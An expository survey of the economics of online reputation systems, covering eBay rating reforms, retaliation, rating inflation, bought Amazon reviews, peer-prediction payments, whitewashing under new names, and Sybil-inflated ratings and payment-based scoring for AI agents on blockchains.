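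Buyers seem to learn about sellers quickly. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model to eBay data and a survey, and estimates that ratings reveal a seller's type with more than 95 percent accuracy after 25 transactions, even though ratings are biased. The median seller in Cabral and Hortaçsu's sample had 397 positive ratings. If types never change, buyers already know such a seller's type almost for certain, so the seller can't be keeping its service good to convince them of it. Either good service comes naturally to most established sellers, or they fear the kind of punishment that repeated-game models describe, or buyers worry that a seller may have changed.

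### Do ratings improve sellers or remove them?

To separate moral hazard from adverse selection, researchers need a change in sellers' incentives that is unrelated to the sellers themselves. eBay made such a change in May 2008, when it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Buyers could then complain without fear of retaliation, so bad service became more likely to show up in a seller's record. Two research teams studied the change and reached different conclusions.

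Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users who had been selling in five product categories in May 2007. They measured service with a separate set of anonymous star ratings, which eBay had introduced a year before the reform and did not alter. The average rating rose by 0.058 from 4.706. Because almost all eBay scores lie close to the maximum, this rise was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers with below-median scores improved by 0.090, and the others by 0.032.

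These estimates compare each seller with its own earlier record, so the departure of bad sellers cannot explain them. Departures also did not clearly increase. About 1.2 percent of sellers left each month before the reform, and the estimated change was 0.04 percentage points. Klein and colleagues concluded that the reform worked mainly by reducing moral hazard. In 470 earlier complaints, the most common problems were poor communication and items that never arrived, and they argued that sellers could fix most such problems easily. The evidence on departures is weaker than their conclusion suggests, though, because the margin of error includes an increase of about a third in the departure rate.

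Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, used eBay's internal records of every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009. After the reform, low star ratings fell by 19 percent and disputes by 17 percent. Negative ratings halved, even though buyers could now leave them more safely. They attributed between 49 and 77 percent of the overall improvement to reduced adverse selection and the rest to reduced moral hazard.

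Part of the disagreement is about what counts as selection. Suppose a careful seller and a careless one each make 100 sales, with bad outcomes on 2 and 10 percent of them. After a reform, the careless seller's rate improves to 8 percent but its sales fall to 50, while the careful seller's sales grow to 150. The market's overall rate of bad outcomes falls from 6 to 3.5 percent. If neither seller's conduct had changed, the shift in sales would have lowered the rate to 4 percent, accounting for 80 percent of the improvement. If their market shares had stayed the same, better conduct would have lowered it to 5 percent, leaving 60 percent of the improvement to selection. Both calculations attribute most of the improvement to selection, even though no seller left the market.

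Hui and colleagues count this kind of shrinkage as selection because many professional sellers who give up on eBay still occasionally sell a used phone there. They found that before the reform, each time a seller retaliated against a complaint was associated with 18 fewer sales by that seller over the next six months. After the reform, the figure was about 72.

Klein and colleagues also looked for shrinkage and found no significant effect, so the definition does not settle everything. Hui and colleagues reply that a sample of sellers chosen a year before the reform contains too many survivors, who are less likely to leave. When they applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, selection still accounted for 48 to 58 percent of the improvement. In Hui and colleagues' own data, the exit rate rose by either 1.6 or 16.5 percent, depending on how long a seller had to be inactive to count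 as gone.

Both teams nevertheless found that sellers who stayed gave better service, so some of the bad service before 2008 was a choice. This is the most direct support in the eBay data for the moral hazard models. The evidence is weaker because eBay changed the rules for everyone at once, which left no comparison group. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that other events on eBay or in the wider economy may have contributed to the improvement.

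eBay also disciplines sellers by means other than ratings. It awards badges to sellers who meet its standards, and it has added a buyer protection program. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, 2016) examines how the two interact. Buyer protection reduced the extra price that sellers earned from a badge, as one would expect if protected buyers care less whom they buy from. Sellers' quality rose and more low-quality sellers left, although in the basic model a smaller premium should weaken the incentive to be honest. The platform's own enforcement presumably replaced some of the discipline that reputation had provided, so good conduct on eBay is not proof that ratings produced it.

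Protection can also have the opposite effect. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, and found that stronger buyer protection was associated with less favorable ratings of sellers. In their model, buyers who feel safe are less careful about whom they trust, which attracts dishonest sellers and can lead them to cheat more.

*Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) found that when eBay made its badge for sellers with good records harder to earn, some established sellers improved their service to keep it. More new sellers also entered the markets where the badge had become harder to get. Newcomers may be at less of a disadvantage when fewer established sellers have the badge.

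### Checking the goods themselves

Most of these studies infer a seller's effort from ratings or complaints, but a late parcel may be the post office's fault, and a rating may depend on the buyer's mood. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters see every decision, but students playing for small sums may not behave like people who sell for a living.

To check quality in a real market, Jin and Kato bought ungraded baseball cards on eBay, where sellers had stated what grade they thought each card deserved, and sent the cards to the official grading agency. According to Cabral and Hortaçsu's summary, sellers with better reputations were more honest about their cards, but price differences did not fully compensate buyers for the losses they could expect from dishonest sellers. Buyers were apparently too trusting, which weakens the threat of lost sales on which the models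 depend. We also can't tell from the test whether good reputations made sellers more honest or resulted from their honesty.

Jin and Leslie's work on Los Angeles restaurants comes closer to showing a change in conduct. After restaurants had to display official hygiene grades, hospitalizations fell, and the researchers attributed the fall to greater effort by restaurants. They also found that chains and restaurants with many repeat customers had stronger incentives to keep clean, as the theory predicts for businesses with more future trade to lose. However, the grades came from inspectors rather than customers, so they were free of many of the errors and biases that affect online ratings.

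## What happens when feedback is missing, false or bought?

Hygiene inspectors have little reason to overrate a restaurant, but online ratings come from customers, some of whom forget to leave a rating, fear the seller's reply or have been paid to give five stars. In Dellarocas's model of a marketplace, an honest seller loses 0.25 per sale to bad luck when every buyer reports truthfully. False and missing reports can increase that loss greatly or not at all, depending on which ratings they affect.

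### Corrupted ratings in the formula

Let α′ be the probability of a bad rating after honest effort, and β′ the probability after cheating. If every buyer reports truthfully, these equal α and β, the probabilities of a bad outcome. To deter cheating, a bad rating must now cost the seller at least c/(β′ − α′), so an honest seller loses, on average,

α′c/(β′ − α′) = c/(β′/α′ − 1).

The second form shows that the loss depends only on the ratio between the probability of a bad rating after cheating and its probability after honest effort. When ratings are truthful, this ratio is 9 and the loss is 2/8 = 0.25.

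The required value-to-cost ratio ρ changes too. Bids still depend on real outcomes, because buyers pay for the good they expect to get, so only one of the two β − α factors in the original condition becomes β′ − α′. If the platform shows only the latest rating, ρ must exceed

1/[δ(β − α)(β′ − α′)].

Dellarocas proved both results for buyers who misreport at random, equally often after good and bad outcomes, and analyzed missing ratings separately. The last two rows of the table go beyond those proofs by applying the same incentive argument to other kinds of corruption. They assume that everyone knows how common the corruption is and that hiding a rating costs nothing. The table uses w = 10, c = 2 and δ = 0.99, so the actual value of ρ is 5.

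| What happens to the ratings | α′ | β′ | Honest seller's loss per sale | Required ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All are truthful | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| 20% are wrong at random | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 2.63 |
| Half of all bad ratings disappear | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.16 |
| Rivals force a bad rating on 20% of sales | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.97 |
| Only cheats hide bad ratings, and hide half | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 3.61 |

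Random errors are so harmful because they give honest sellers some bad ratings and let cheats avoid some. Once more than about 34 percent of ratings are wrong, the equilibrium behind the table no longer exists. Above 41 percent, the seller can do no better than cheat every buyer. At 42 percent, a bad rating is only 1.3 times as likely after cheating, and deterring cheating would cost an honest seller 6.81 per sale, while honesty earns only 6 more than constant cheating before that cost is subtracted.

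If half of all bad ratings go missing, the loss stays the same, because the penalty doubles to 5 but an honest seller incurs it half as often. However, the requirement on ρ becomes stricter. A good worth 5 would support the equilibrium if all ratings appeared, but not if half the bad ones were missing.

False praise has the same effect as missing complaints if honest sellers and cheats receive it equally. If 20 percent of sales got a good rating whatever happened, the loss would stay at 0.25, but the same number of false complaints would raise it to 0.88. Cheats, however, have more complaints to hide. If only cheats hid complaints, the loss would rise to 0.57. It would fall back to 0.25 if unlucky honest sellers also hid half of theirs.

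### How to count silence

When a buyer leaves no rating, the platform can count the missing rating as good, count it as bad, or ignore it. Dellarocas found that counting it as good gives the seller the highest possible payoff. Suppose half of all satisfied buyers leave no rating. If the platform counts missing ratings as bad, α′ rises to 0.55 and β′ to 0.95, and an honest seller loses 2.75 per sale. If it counts them as good, the loss stays at 0.25. Ignoring missing ratings works equally well only if satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to leave a rating.

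eBay ignored missing ratings at the time, and Dellarocas suggested that it award a positive one by default after a deadline. This policy has a price, because it divides the required ρ by the share of dissatisfied buyers who complain. If only one in ten does, ρ has to exceed 15.8, about three times its value in the example. The policy therefore suits goods that are worth far more than they cost.

It also helps less where almost every satisfied buyer leaves a rating. Silence is then a strong sign of a bad outcome, so a platform can count it as a complaint with little harm to honest sellers and keep the required ρ low.

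### Retaliation

Before eBay's 2008 reform, a seller who received a complaint could respond by rating the buyer negatively. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for this pattern in about 700,000 eBay transactions. Some correlation between the two sides' ratings is natural, since a bad transaction might leave both unhappy, but it was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, compared with about three days after receiving a positive one.

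Fear of retaliation seems to have kept many buyers from complaining. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 percent of eBay transactions. Yet 67 percent of the users in one of their samples had a perfect score. This counts against Dellarocas's earlier suggestion that eBay had few complaints because it had few unhappy buyers.

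In the formula, the damage depends on whether buyers fear cheats more than honest sellers. If they are equally reluctant to complain about both, the effect is the same as losing a share of all bad ratings. If cheats retaliate more often than honest sellers, the effect is closer to the last row of the table.

A ban on all reciprocal rating could have made matters worse, because reciprocity also encourages people to record good transactions. Sellers left a rating 87 percent of the time when the buyer had already done so, and 51 percent of the time otherwise. Bolton and colleagues therefore compared two milder changes. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. The other kept the open system but added a separate score that only buyers could give and that sellers could not see before rating the buyer.

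RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, adopted hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers also received fewer ratings. These figures can't show whether trade improved, so the researchers ran a laboratory market with 192 students.

In each of 60 rounds, a seller auctioned a good to three buyers, took the winner's money and then chose the good's quality, between 0 and 100 percent. Buyers paid automatically and had no way to misbehave, so a seller who gave a buyer a negative rating could only be retaliating. Participants switched between buying and selling, so a bad rating received as a buyer could hurt later sales.

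With the open system, traders achieved 47 percent of the possible gains. The added buyer-only score raised efficiency by 27 percent. Hidden ratings raised it by 16 percent, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Under hidden ratings, the share of buyers leaving a rating also fell from about 80 to 68 percent. Very poor quality drew bad ratings under all three systems. Buyers became harsher mainly towards goods of 40 to 99 percent quality, so fear of retaliation had apparently hidden moderate failures more than outright fraud.

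eBay adopted the buyer-only score in 2007, in the form of the anonymous star ratings that Klein and colleagues later used.

### Rating inflation

Hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them does not stop people from rating generously. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labor market that already hid ratings this way. The share of freelancers' contracts that earned a perfect five stars still rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. Average scores also rose over time in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

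Better work could explain rising scores, so Filippas and colleagues compared them with other signs of satisfaction. For a time, the platform also asked employers for a private score that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. These private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28 percent gave four or more stars in public. Employers who called the work "terrible" in written comments gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues attribute more than half of the overall rise to lower standards.

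Their explanation is that employers don't like to damage a freelancer's prospects. As average scores rise, a four-star score looks worse to future employers and does more harm. Fewer employers are then willing to give it, so the average rises again.

After collecting private scores from employers for ten months, the platform began to publish each freelancer's average. It updated the averages in batches so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores started to rise immediately, although the tone of written comments hardly changed. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation from freelancers who couldn't identify them, so they were probably giving higher scores to avoid hurting the freelancers.

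Ratings can stay useful as scores rise, because buyers can learn that 4.5 stars is a poor score. But ratings lose information when good and mediocre work both get the maximum. A platform that tries to discipline sellers by making ratings matter more may not deter more cheating. The deterrent is the penalty for a bad rating multiplied by β′ − α′, the extra chance of getting one by cheating. If doubling the penalty makes buyers half as willing to complain, the deterrent is no stronger than before.

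### The price of a forged record

If a seller can have any bad rating removed for a fee k, a bad rating never costs the seller more than k. When k is below the 2.50 needed to deter cheating in the example, the seller earns more by cheating, however patient the seller is and however severely buyers would punish a bad record.

The same limit follows from comparing the cost of looking honest with the cost of honest effort. Cheating produces 0.8 more bad ratings per sale than honest effort does, so at k = 2.50 a cheat pays 0.8 × 2.50 = 2 per sale to match an honest seller's record, which is the same as the cost of honest effort. If a cheat can match that record for less than honest effort costs, ratings don't deter cheating. Pei's result on firms that erase their records depends on the same comparison.

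Sellers who can't remove bad ratings may be able to outnumber them with false good ones. If a platform shows only the percentage of good ratings, a cheat who makes ten sales might get about nine bad ratings and one good one. He would then need 80 more good ones to reach the 90 percent that an honest seller would have. That is eight false ratings per sale, so forgery is cheaper than honesty if each one costs less than 0.25. The price of a false rating depends partly on how easily one party can open many accounts.

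### Bought reviews

Amazon sellers have bought reviews by recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) followed these groups for *The Market for Fake Reviews* and found about 23 of them on an average day in 2020, with around 16,000 members each. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the reviewer through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, the seller also pays a commission, which averages $6.24.

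Amazon labels the review a verified purchase because the reviewer actually buys the product. Requiring a purchase makes forgery less expensive than it might seem, because the refund mostly returns money that the seller has just received. The seller's real expense is the product plus fees, which is smaller for a shoddy product than for a good one. The requirement therefore costs least for the sellers it is most important to stop.

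He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. Soon after recruitment of reviewers began, average ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, which may explain part of the increase. However, a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy allowed the researchers to isolate the effect of the manipulation, and they found that it increased sales substantially.

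The data don't support the theory that good new products use bought reviews to get noticed and then earn real praise. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon when recruitment began. After recruitment stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. The increase was larger for products listed for less than 60 days, and two months later more than a fifth of their ratings were one-star.

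Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of these products, compared with 23 percent for products whose sellers were not seen buying reviews, so it could evidently identify many of the fakes. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. Sellers had usually collected the extra sales by the time Amazon acted, and He and colleagues did not see Amazon ban sellers or push their products down the search results.

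Language models have made fake reviews almost free to write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people asked to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Language models given the same task did no better, and sometimes did worse. Reading reviews carefully therefore gives buyers little protection against fakes.

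These experiments tested only the text of reviews. A platform can also examine payments, account histories and review timing, which still take money or effort to forge. This protection is weaker for digital services, where a genuine purchase may cost a fraction of a cent.

### Paying for honest reports

A platform could also pay buyers to report honestly, but it usually doesn't know the truth and can only compare one buyer's report with another's. Simply rewarding agreement fails. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good one satisfies 85 percent of buyers and a poor one 45 percent. A buyer who has a bad experience will think the product is probably poor, but will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.54. If paid for agreement, this buyer does better to report a good experience.

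*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this problem with a method called peer prediction. The platform uses each buyer's report to forecast what another buyer will say, and pays the first buyer according to how good the forecast was. In the paper's example, the forecast probability that the other buyer will be satisfied is 0.54 after a negative report and 0.71 after a positive one. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report, plus a constant to keep it positive.

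Leaving out the constant, a buyer who had a bad experience can expect the following payments:

- An honest report earns 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46, or about −0.69.
- A false report earns 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29, or about −0.75.

A buyer therefore does best by being honest, provided the other buyer is honest too. The platform can do this arithmetic for buyers, but they have to trust it to do so.

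The platform can outweigh a bribe by multiplying all the payments. In this example the gain from honesty is so small that outweighing a bribe of 1 requires payments about 15 times as large. The best and worst payments would then differ by more than 13, and which one a buyer got would depend largely on a stranger's experience.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. If all buyers agree to report good experiences, each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. No single buyer gains by breaking the agreement. Miller and colleagues propose to fund each buyer's payment from the others', so that the group can't profit from colluding. They would also wait until everyone has reported before choosing at random whose reports to compare, and send in an outside expert when the pattern looks suspicious. These measures make collusion harder, but buyers who agree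 on their reports in advance still avoid the effort of judging the product.

Peer prediction also assumes that a product's quality is fixed, so one buyer's experience helps to predict another's. Under moral hazard this may not be true. In Dellarocas's best equilibrium, for instance, a bad outcome from a seller with a clean record is due only to chance, so it tells the buyer nothing about anyone else's experience. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, point out that the usual payments for honest reports may fail when the seller can choose a different level of effort for each buyer. Dellarocas therefore seems too optimistic in thinking that such payments would be easy to add to the marketplace.

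Their alternative relies on customers who come back. They give the example of a pizza delivery firm that charges 1 per order. A prompt delivery costs the firm 0.8 and arrives on time 99 percent of the time. The customer could instead go to a reliable restaurant and pay 1.2. Each order works as follows:

1. The customer pays, and the firm decides whether to make an effort.
2. If the pizza is late, the firm can admit it and refund the customer, in which case nobody leaves a rating.
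3. If the firm claims that the delivery was good, the customer rates it.
4. A negative rating damages the firm's reputation and also costs the customer a small fine, for example 0.01.

The fine discourages false complaints. An honest customer never pays it in the equilibrium that Jurca and Faltings describe, because the firm always makes an effort and refunds any late order. If the firm refused a refund, the customer would switch to the restaurant for good. A refund costs the firm 1, and each future order earns it an average of 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19. Refunding is therefore worthwhile if the firm's discount factor from one of that customer's orders to the next is above 0.84.

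In other equilibria, customers report less honestly. A customer without a good alternative may put up with an occasional late pizza and rate it as on time to avoid the fine. Jurca and Faltings show that better alternatives limit the amount of cheating that customers will tolerate. A customer can also pay the fine a few times to convince the firm that future complaints will be honest too, which gives the firm a reason to improve.

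The customer and the firm still both gain from hiding a bad delivery, since a good rating saves the customer the fine and protects the firm's reputation. Jurca and Faltings prove that customers never leave a negative rating in any equilibrium where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. A newcomer who sees no negative ratings therefore can't tell whether the firm delivers on time or its regular customers give late deliveries good ratings.

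## What if a cheating seller can return under a new name?

A bad rating hurts a seller only while the seller keeps the account. On many platforms, opening another account takes little more than a new email address. Economists call it whitewashing when a seller abandons a damaged identity and returns under a new one. Klein and Leffler had to assume that sellers could not do this.

Whitewashing removes all deterrence if newcomers start with a clean record. Suppose a platform shows only a seller's latest rating and treats newcomers as if theirs were good. In the running example, buyers bid 9 after a good rating and about 6.5 after a bad one. A seller with a bad rating can open a new account and collect 9 again. It loses nothing from the bad rating, so it has no reason to spend 2 on honest effort. Buyers expect this and bid only 1, the expected value of a good from a seller known to cheat. Dellarocas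 showed that the market reaches this outcome no matter how valuable the good is.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also hurts the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe an impostor who spent months deceiving an online support group for parents of premature babies. Members then agreed to prove to a coordinator that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

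Their model shows how much of this distrust is unavoidable. Traders meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. Each period, a share x of traders leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives.

If names are permanent, traders can prevent deliberate cheating by refusing to cooperate only with those who misbehaved in the previous period. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Traders could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. But then a single malicious trader or accidental mistake would end all cooperation, and in a large market someone makes a mistake in almost every period.

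A more robust convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established traders cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers, who must tolerate it. Suppose 10 percent of traders leave each period. A trader who cheats an established partner and then changes names gains 1 today but will be a newcomer next period. If established traders cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time, a newcomer expects to earn 1.11 less in that period than an established trader. The cheater has a 90 percent chance of still being in the market, so the expected loss is 1, which cancels the gain.

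The dues take about 0.53 from the 10 that the average trader would otherwise earn over a lifetime. In general, if a share x of traders leaves each period, the market loses a share x/(2 − x) of the possible gains. This loss is about 5 percent when a tenth of traders leave and 11 percent when a fifth do.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market where mistakes are rare but do happen, no equilibrium can do significantly better than one that punishes newcomers, even though punishing traders who have done nothing wrong looks wasteful. Newcomers must on average be worse off than established traders, because otherwise a trader could gain by cheating and starting again under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to let established traders take advantage of newcomers, since the established traders gain part of what the newcomers lose. Restricting newcomers to small transactions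 would waste more.

In practice, newcomers' dues can be mild. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping but send goods to an established buyer at once. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

An entry fee can replace the dues, and it wastes nothing if the market returns the money to its members. But some members might then stay just to collect these payments, and a fee high enough to stop rich traders from cheating can keep poor ones out. Suppose rich traders care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones, and 10 percent of traders leave each period. The fee would have to be more than 100 to stop a rich trader from cheating, but a poor trader can expect to earn only about 10 from the market and so would not join.

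Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. An intermediary checks who the person is, then certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. This uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature, which they compare to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People can still trade under ordinary names, but nobody trusts those, so honest newcomers choose the permanent kind and avoid being treated worse while they build a reputation. The scheme needs an intermediary who can tell people apart, which is harder when the trader is software that its owner can copy.

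### Starting with the worst record

In Dellarocas's marketplace, the platform can prevent whitewashing by starting every newcomer with a record full of bad ratings. A new account is then never better than an old one, so nobody gains by switching. Each bad rating on the record lowers the seller's future profit by c/[δ(β − α)]. If the platform shows N ratings, the cost of entry is therefore

N × c/[δ(β − α)].

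With c = 2, δ = 0.99 and β − α = 0.8, this is about 2.5 when the platform shows one rating and about 76 when it shows thirty. A seller who could start with a clean record and never change names would expect future profits worth 675. Entry therefore reduces that value by less than half a percent with one rating and by about 11 percent with thirty.

When sellers can change names, showing one rating is strictly better than showing more, although the number shown makes no difference to the best payoff when they cannot. Dellarocas proved that even publishing every past rating could not improve on showing one.

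With one rating, a newcomer is in the same position as an established seller whose last sale went badly. The newcomer is honest only part of the time, so buyers bid about 6.5 for its first good. With thirty ratings, the first bid is about 5.7, and the seller has to replace the bad ratings gradually.

A platform could deter cheating just as well by charging about 2.5 for each new account and starting newcomers with a clean record. Sellers would lose as much as before, but newcomers would be honest from their first sale and the platform would keep the fee. But the right fee depends on the cost of honest effort. If sellers' costs differ, a fee large enough to deter those with high costs may keep out others who sell very little.

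### When a good reputation raises the temptation

In the examples so far, cheating has saved the seller a fixed 2 per sale. A seller who handles customers' money may gain more from cheating as its reputation grows, because customers entrust more to a seller they trust. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller who can steal what customers have entrusted to it and then start again.

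Each seller has a reputation score, F, and a maturity, M, which measures how much evidence supports that score. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business that customers bring. A high score attracts more business when a long record supports it, and v is zero if either F or M is zero.

An honest seller earns a fee f on each unit of business and pays for the quality of its service. A seller who steals takes a share θ of the business entrusted to it, then pays a cost κ to re-establish itself. Its payoff in that period is

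θv(F, M) − κ.

Leaving aside the cost of good service, which only adds to the temptation, theft brings in more than one period of honest work when

(θ − f)v(F, M) > κ.

In the paper's main numerical example, θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κ = 0.05 and the largest possible v is 1. Theft then beats a single honest period whenever v is above 0.08, which includes almost any established seller. Only the prospect of future business can keep such a seller honest. Let V be the most the seller can earn from a given position onwards. Taking the future into account, theft pays when

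θv − κ + δV(new identity) > fv − cost of quality + δV(current reputation, updated).

A better reputation raises both sides, because the seller has more to steal and more to lose. Gatta and colleagues find which effect is stronger when each sale changes the reputation very little. Honesty then brings in roughly fv every period, worth fv/(1 − δ) in total, while theft brings in θv once. The temptation therefore grows with reputation if

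θ > f/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, below the 0.7 that a thief can take. Honesty is worth 0.6v, and theft is worth 0.7v minus about 0.045 for having to start again, so sellers steal only if they handle more than about 45 percent of the maximum business. At δ = 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v, so no seller steals.

A rating system that lets thieves keep most of their reputation can be worse than one that lets them start afresh under a new name. If each new rating has a weight of 1 percent in the average, one theft lowers a perfect score of 1 only to 0.99, and the seller keeps its long record. Gatta and colleagues show that theft becomes more attractive the more reputation survives it. When they solved the model numerically, forcing thieves to start again generally reduced the range of situations in which theft was worthwhile.

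In the model, customers' behavior is fixed, so customers keep entrusting money to sellers who are about to steal it. Customers who understood the calculation would limit how much they left with any one seller, but each would also need to know how much the others had entrusted to that seller.

### AI agents on public blockchains

Changing names is very easy in some of the markets where AI agents trade with one another. These markets run on public blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. People can open as many accounts as they like without proving who they are.

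ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping public records about AI agents on such ledgers. Each agent has an entry in an identity registry, with a link to a file describing its services. In a separate reputation registry, any account except those of the agent's owner and authorized operators can rate the agent by posting a number and a label such as "quality". A third registry records independent checks of agents' work.

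Agents can pay one another through x402, a protocol named after the web's "402 Payment Required" message. When an agent requests a service, the provider's server replies with a price. The agent resends the request with a signed authorization to pay, and an intermediary submits the payment to the blockchain. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

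*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the ERC-8004 records on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 through May 13. It found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. By October, the number of identities across blockchain-based AI markets had grown past 550,000, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

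Many of the reviewers appear to be Sybil identities, meaning accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged groups of reviewers funded by the same account. They then recalculated agents' scores without the reviews from those groups.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as Sybil | Rated agents left with no valid feedback | Median cost of posting one rating |
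| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Shared funding doesn't prove common control, because a company might fund the accounts of unrelated users. But the largest flagged groups also behaved like automated campaigns, working through long lists of agents and reusing the same scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers posted all 29,444 ratings.

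Some of the flagged reviews were unfavorable. Among agents with both flagged and other reviews, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The registry has few defences against such campaigns. It bans owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything, and at least 98.7 percent of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer that x402 uses for its main stablecoin.

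Ratings also have no fixed scale, so the registry's simple average can mix scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought the average to zero. The standard's designers expected other services to filter the ratings before anyone relied on them, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems needed for this did not yet exist.

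An identity in the registry is also a token that its owner can transfer. A dishonest seller could therefore buy an agent that already has a good record, although the ledger would show the change of owner.

### Is it worth forging a rating?

A false rating on Base costs $0.0027, far less than an Amazon seller pays for a fake review. But the payments are also small. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million x402 payments and found a median of $0.01. Under the forgery-cost rule, ratings deter cheating only if faking an honest seller's record costs at least as much as honest work.

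In the running example, honest effort costs 2 and the good sells for 9. If the ratio is the same for a one-cent sale, honest effort costs about $0.0022. Suppose buyers rated every sale and the platform showed the percentage of good ratings. A cheat would need about eight false ratings per sale to look honest. These would cost about $0.02, nearly ten times as much as honest effort, so forging ratings would cost more than cheating saved, even with ratings this cheap.

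But buyers in these markets rate very few sales. Rated agents on Base average 4.3 ratings each, and Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect rating is enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, equal to seventy one-cent sales. Cheating on all of them would save the seller about $0.16, almost sixty times the price of a forged rating.

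Raising the price of a rating would make forgery less attractive, but it would also discourage honest buyers from leaving ratings, because a buyer who has spent one cent is unlikely to spend another quarter of a cent to warn strangers.

### Ratings based on payments

A payment record avoids this problem because it exists whether or not the buyer leaves a rating. Counting payments alone would not help, since a seller can pay itself from other accounts and lose only the transaction fees. Anduin, a system by researchers at the payments company Circle, counts payments only if they connect a seller to providers that the buyer already uses.

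Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a familiar provider. Two other customers of that provider have paid a seller who is new to the buyer. One customer paid $8 to the provider and $8 to the new seller, and the other paid $1 to each. The system calculates how much money could flow from the buyer to the new seller through the provider and these customers if no link could carry more than the amount already paid along it. In the simplest version, the new seller scores 4 because the buyer's own link carries only $4. The version that performed best multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of connecting customers, which is two, so the score rises to 8.

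A forger can create the connecting customers and have them pay its own service at almost no cost, because it gets the money back. But those customers must also pay the familiar provider, and the forger loses that money. Ramji and colleagues proved that a forger's score cannot exceed what it has paid to providers outside its control, however many accounts it creates.

The test covered 813 buyers who went on to try a new provider. A forger would have to spend $8,259 to rank first in every buyer's list, or 20 percent of the $41,331 that these buyers had spent over 90 days. The same attack would cost $358 against a standard method that counts how many similar customers have used a seller. Targeting only the largest buyer is much cheaper in proportion, at $291, or 2.3 percent of that buyer's spending.

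The proof assumes that the forger doesn't control any provider the buyer already pays. This assumption fails if such a provider secretly refunds the forger. The forger's real cost may also be lower than the figures given, because it may have a use for the service it buys.

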